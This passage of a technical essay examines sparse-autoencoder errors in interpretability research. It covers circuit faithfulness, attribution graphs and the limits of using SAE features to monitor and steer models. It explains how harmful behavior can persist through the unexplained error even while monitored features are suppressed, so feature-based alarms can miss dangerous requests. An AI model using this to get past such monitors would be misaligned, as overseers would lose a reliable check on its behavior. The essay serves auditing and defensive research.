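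Still, the typo results suggest that the residual may be larger on the inputs an attacker would choose than on ordinary text, which is the same distribution shift problem that affected the numerical bounds. An auditor could measure the error on every token and send unusual cases to a person, even without knowing what the error means. A simple threshold would probably raise many false alarms, because Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs reconstruct the same tokens poorly in ordinary text. Comparing each error with the size predicted by their linear formula might work better, since a missing feature that never fired in the auditor's data would make the error larger than predicted. But a harmful request in plain, familiar English might produce an error of ordinary size.

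## What happens when the unexplained part is removed or held fixed

A classifier can detect harmful intent in an SAE's error even if the model never uses that part of its activations. To find out whether the error affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change it and watch the output.

Let $F$ stand for all the computation after some layer, so the model's output is $F(h)$. With $z$ for the SAE's features and $e$ for its error,

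$$h = \hat h(z) + e.$$

Researchers can delete the error by passing on only the reconstruction, so that the model computes $F(\hat h(z))$. They can instead freeze it by computing $e$ once on the original input and adding that same vector back in every later run. If they then change the features from $z$ to $z'$, the model computes $F(\hat h(z') + e)$.

Freezing the error is useful because it lets edits to the features take effect. A recomputed error would cancel any edit, as in the Steerling-8B example.

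But freezing the residual also guarantees a perfect match on the original input, however poor the SAE is. Even a scorecard that gives everyone zero points would pass this check, because its frozen residual would be the applicant's whole score.

Freezing an error can also hide part of an edit's effect. Suppose an early feature raises the logit of a harmful token by 2 through later features and by 3 through changes in a later layer's error. Switching off the early feature lowers the logit by 5 in the real model, but by only 2 in an analysis that freezes the later error. This happens even though the analysis matched the model exactly before the edit, so an exact match doesn't show that the analysis will capture an edit's full effect.

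### Deleting the error

As described earlier, GPT-4 became much worse when researchers deleted an SAE's error. The damage could come from the error's size or from its pointing in directions that strongly affect the model's output. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small by replacing activation vectors with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the original. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological" because the reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. Gurnee measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.

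The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the vector for only one token, so errors that accumulated across a text were not its only cause. The gap also varied a lot between tokens. For many, the reconstruction did about as much damage as a random vector, and for some it did far more.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment and confirmed the result, but they doubted that random directions were a fair comparison. Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction mostly moves the vector in ways that real activations rarely vary. They instead moved it along the difference between two real activation vectors from other texts, or between two artificial vectors with the same means and covariances as real ones. These moves generally changed the predictions about as much as an SAE error of the same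 length, although the comparison still varied between layers.

SAE errors no longer look pathological, but only because the comparison has changed. Deleting them does just as much damage as before. If a model represents concepts as directions, the difference between two real activation vectors is a mixture of those concepts, so an SAE error with a similar effect is not harmless noise. But there is no sign that it is unusually damaging for its size.

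Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activation vectors. These "end-to-end" SAEs tend to have larger errors that affect the output less. When the researchers stretched such an error, the model's predictions changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activation vectors at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A large error can therefore have little effect on ordinary text but change the predictions sharply on an input that makes it somewhat larger.

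### Error nodes in feature circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's internal parts that together produce some behavior. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained SAEs on the activation vector after each layer, and on what each attention and MLP layer adds to it. They treated every feature and every SAE error as a node in a graph, and kept the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the output. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

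One task was to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where "does" is correct and "do" is not. They scored a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the performance when every node outside the circuit takes its average value, $m(M)$ is the performance of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the performance when every node takes its average value.

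Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. But this comparison makes the features look better than they are, because some nodes in the feature circuits are errors, and each error is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. Performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the errors of the activation-vector SAEs, and less when they removed the attention and MLP errors. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different way of choosing nodes. The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

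They also ran the opposite test, removing just a few features and leaving every error in place. This eliminated the model's performance on the task, so in this model the behavior needs both the features and the errors. A reviewer who ran only the second test would see the behavior disappear and could easily conclude that the features alone explain it.

The forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* gives preliminary results on what the errors contribute in a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. On the same kind of verb task, replacing most of the activation-vector errors at the last token with their averages reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, while leaving the errors averaged, raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85.

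The errors therefore seem to matter in this task in large part because they help the model compute features that people can read a few layers later. This is fairly encouraging for monitoring those features, but it makes their origins harder to trace. The post suggests that the errors hold half-finished versions of features that the model builds up over several layers. The errors could also contain features that the SAEs missed. A commenter proposed instead that removing the errors makes the later layers malfunction, because the reconstructions alone are unlike anything those layers normally receive. That can't easily explain why copying in the errors from a sentence with the other verb form pushed the model toward that form. The errors must therefore carry information about the particular sentence.

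The same post shows how an average can mislead. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83, but this figure was distorted by prompts on which the full model was unsure, which bring the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero. Without those prompts, the mean was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

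### Anthropic's attribution graphs

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace that layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activation vector at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

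The first test removed the errors everywhere. This produced a "replacement model" in which transcoder features replace all the MLP layers and only the attention layers are original. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on all text is probably higher. Still, a reviewer who studied only the features would be studying a model that often gives a different answer from the original.

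To explain a particular answer, they then added back the missing part of the MLP output at every layer and token, as error nodes frozen at their values for that prompt. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, and the scaling factors in the normalization layers. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which researchers can draw as an attribution graph. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes contain whatever the transcoders fail to capture. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same procedure with a separate transcoder for each layer.

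In the graph, an error node sends influence to other nodes but receives none. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this matters with two scores:

- Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt's tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.
- Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, without starting at an error.

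For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its input from a second feature, and the second gets 80% from a token, with errors supplying the rest at each step. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is only $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. With more steps like these, a larger share of the output would trace back to errors.

Here are some reported scores:

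| Source | Model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate transcoders, one graph | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoder, same prompt | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, best result | Qwen3-8B | 0.617 | 0.902 |

*CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that can use more features in the layers that are harder to reconstruct. Its transcoder leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of features, the unexplained share was over 40% in the middle layers, and the new method lowered it there by less than two percentage points. The models and prompts differ too much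 to show a trend, but in the largest of the openly available models, well over a third of the influence still starts at errors.

These scores don't distinguish positive from negative influence, so they have the same weakness as Steerling-8B's concept share. They also don't measure whether people can understand the nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from ordinary neurons, and notes that a graph with all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1. There is no error because nothing has been approximated, but the graph is as hard to understand as the MLP layers.

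People also usually look at a simplified graph, in which the nodes that researchers drop count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The unexplained part can be especially large on prompts that matter for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training text.

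Freezing the attention patterns also hides part of the model's computation. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of a feature active near option B. The graph didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the frozen version predicts the effects of edits. They made the same change in the frozen version and the original model, then compared the results one layer later. The effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true effect. The difference grew considerably over further layers. A perfect match on the original prompt is therefore weak evidence about the effects of edits.

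### Are the circuits specific and repeatable?

A circuit that passes the usual tests may still not describe how a model does a task in general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent (the same parts appear across different examples of a task) and specific (removing a circuit harms its task more than others). They used six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

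They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP layers), from single neurons and, for Gemma 2 2B only, from SAE features. For each example they kept the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The circuit for a task consists of the units that appear in at least half of its examples. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Circuit made of | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost on the circuit's own task |
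|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The last column compares removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of other tasks, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. Components are consistent but not specific, since every task seems to need the same MLP layers. Neurons and features are specific but not consistent. Features have one clear advantage over neurons, since their circuits are about a tenth the size.

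For the feature circuits, Li and Subramani computed each SAE's error on the original input and froze it. On their prompts, the unexplained fraction of variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. So when they removed features at layer 22, the frozen error, with about half the variance, stayed in place. The remaining accuracy could have come from features outside the circuit or from the frozen errors, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these.

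A feature circuit can leave out features that determine the model's answer. In one task, the model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other by naming the recipient. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each sentence made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. If harmful behavior works this way, an auditor who collects the features common to a sample of harmful prompts could miss the ones that produce the behavior on a new prompt, in addition to anything hidden in the SAE error.

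Researchers usually test whether a circuit reproduces a model's correct answers, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that an established hand-built circuit for this task failed to reproduce many of the model's mistakes. Adding back selected attention heads that the circuit had left out recovered many of those mistakes while mostly preserving the correct answers. Researchers may therefore be discarding the components that explain bad behavior because they aren't needed for good behavior.

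### A real cause need not be the only route

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that behavior targeted for suppression could persist through the SAE error even while the targeted features stayed suppressed.

This doesn't mean that the features were irrelevant. Suppose the lender's card gives an applicant 540 points, including 40 for job history, and the network adds nothing. Removing the job points lowers the total to 500, and the lender rejects the applicant, so the job points were a cause of the approval. A second applicant has the same card points, but the network adds 25. Removing the job points leaves 525, which is still enough for a loan. The removal lowers both totals by 40 points but changes the lender's decision only for the first applicant.

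Cui and colleagues distinguish a causal handle, which changes the behavior when someone intervenes on it, from a complete bottleneck, which every route to the behavior must pass through. Steering researchers usually suppress a feature and observe that the behavior stops. This shows that the feature is a causal handle. To show that it is a complete bottleneck, they would have to rule out every other route, including routes through the error, which most of these experiments leave in place.

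### What features are still good for

Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may not need a bottleneck. Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in data where gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely partly on gender. A person then looked through the features it used and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 89.0%. They needed no balanced examples to do this, and it would have been much harder with neurons because people find them less interpretable.

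Attribution graphs also contain useful information despite their error nodes. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the influence between two features in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching one of them off. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* found that a classifier trained on the structure of such graphs could predict which steps of a model's written reasoning were wrong. The signs of error differed between kinds of task, so such a monitor would probably need training data for each kind.

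The reply is convincing within limits. An alarm based on a weapons feature is useful if it catches many dangerous requests, whatever else the SAE misses, and steering is useful if it makes harmful answers less common. But when the alarm doesn't go off, that is much weaker evidence that a request is safe than an alarm is that a request is dangerous, because the request may have affected the model through the SAE's error. And if suppressing a feature stops a behavior on 1,000 test prompts, this shows only that it works on prompts of that kind, with the errors those prompts produced.

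An auditor can test how much a particular safeguard depends on the error. After suppressing the chosen features, the auditor can take the prompts that still produce harmful answers, replace their errors with those from similar harmless prompts, and run the model again. If the harmful answers mostly disappear, the error was probably carrying something that contributed to them. The same swap on ordinary prompts is a necessary control, because mixing activations from two texts can also make a model fail at everything.
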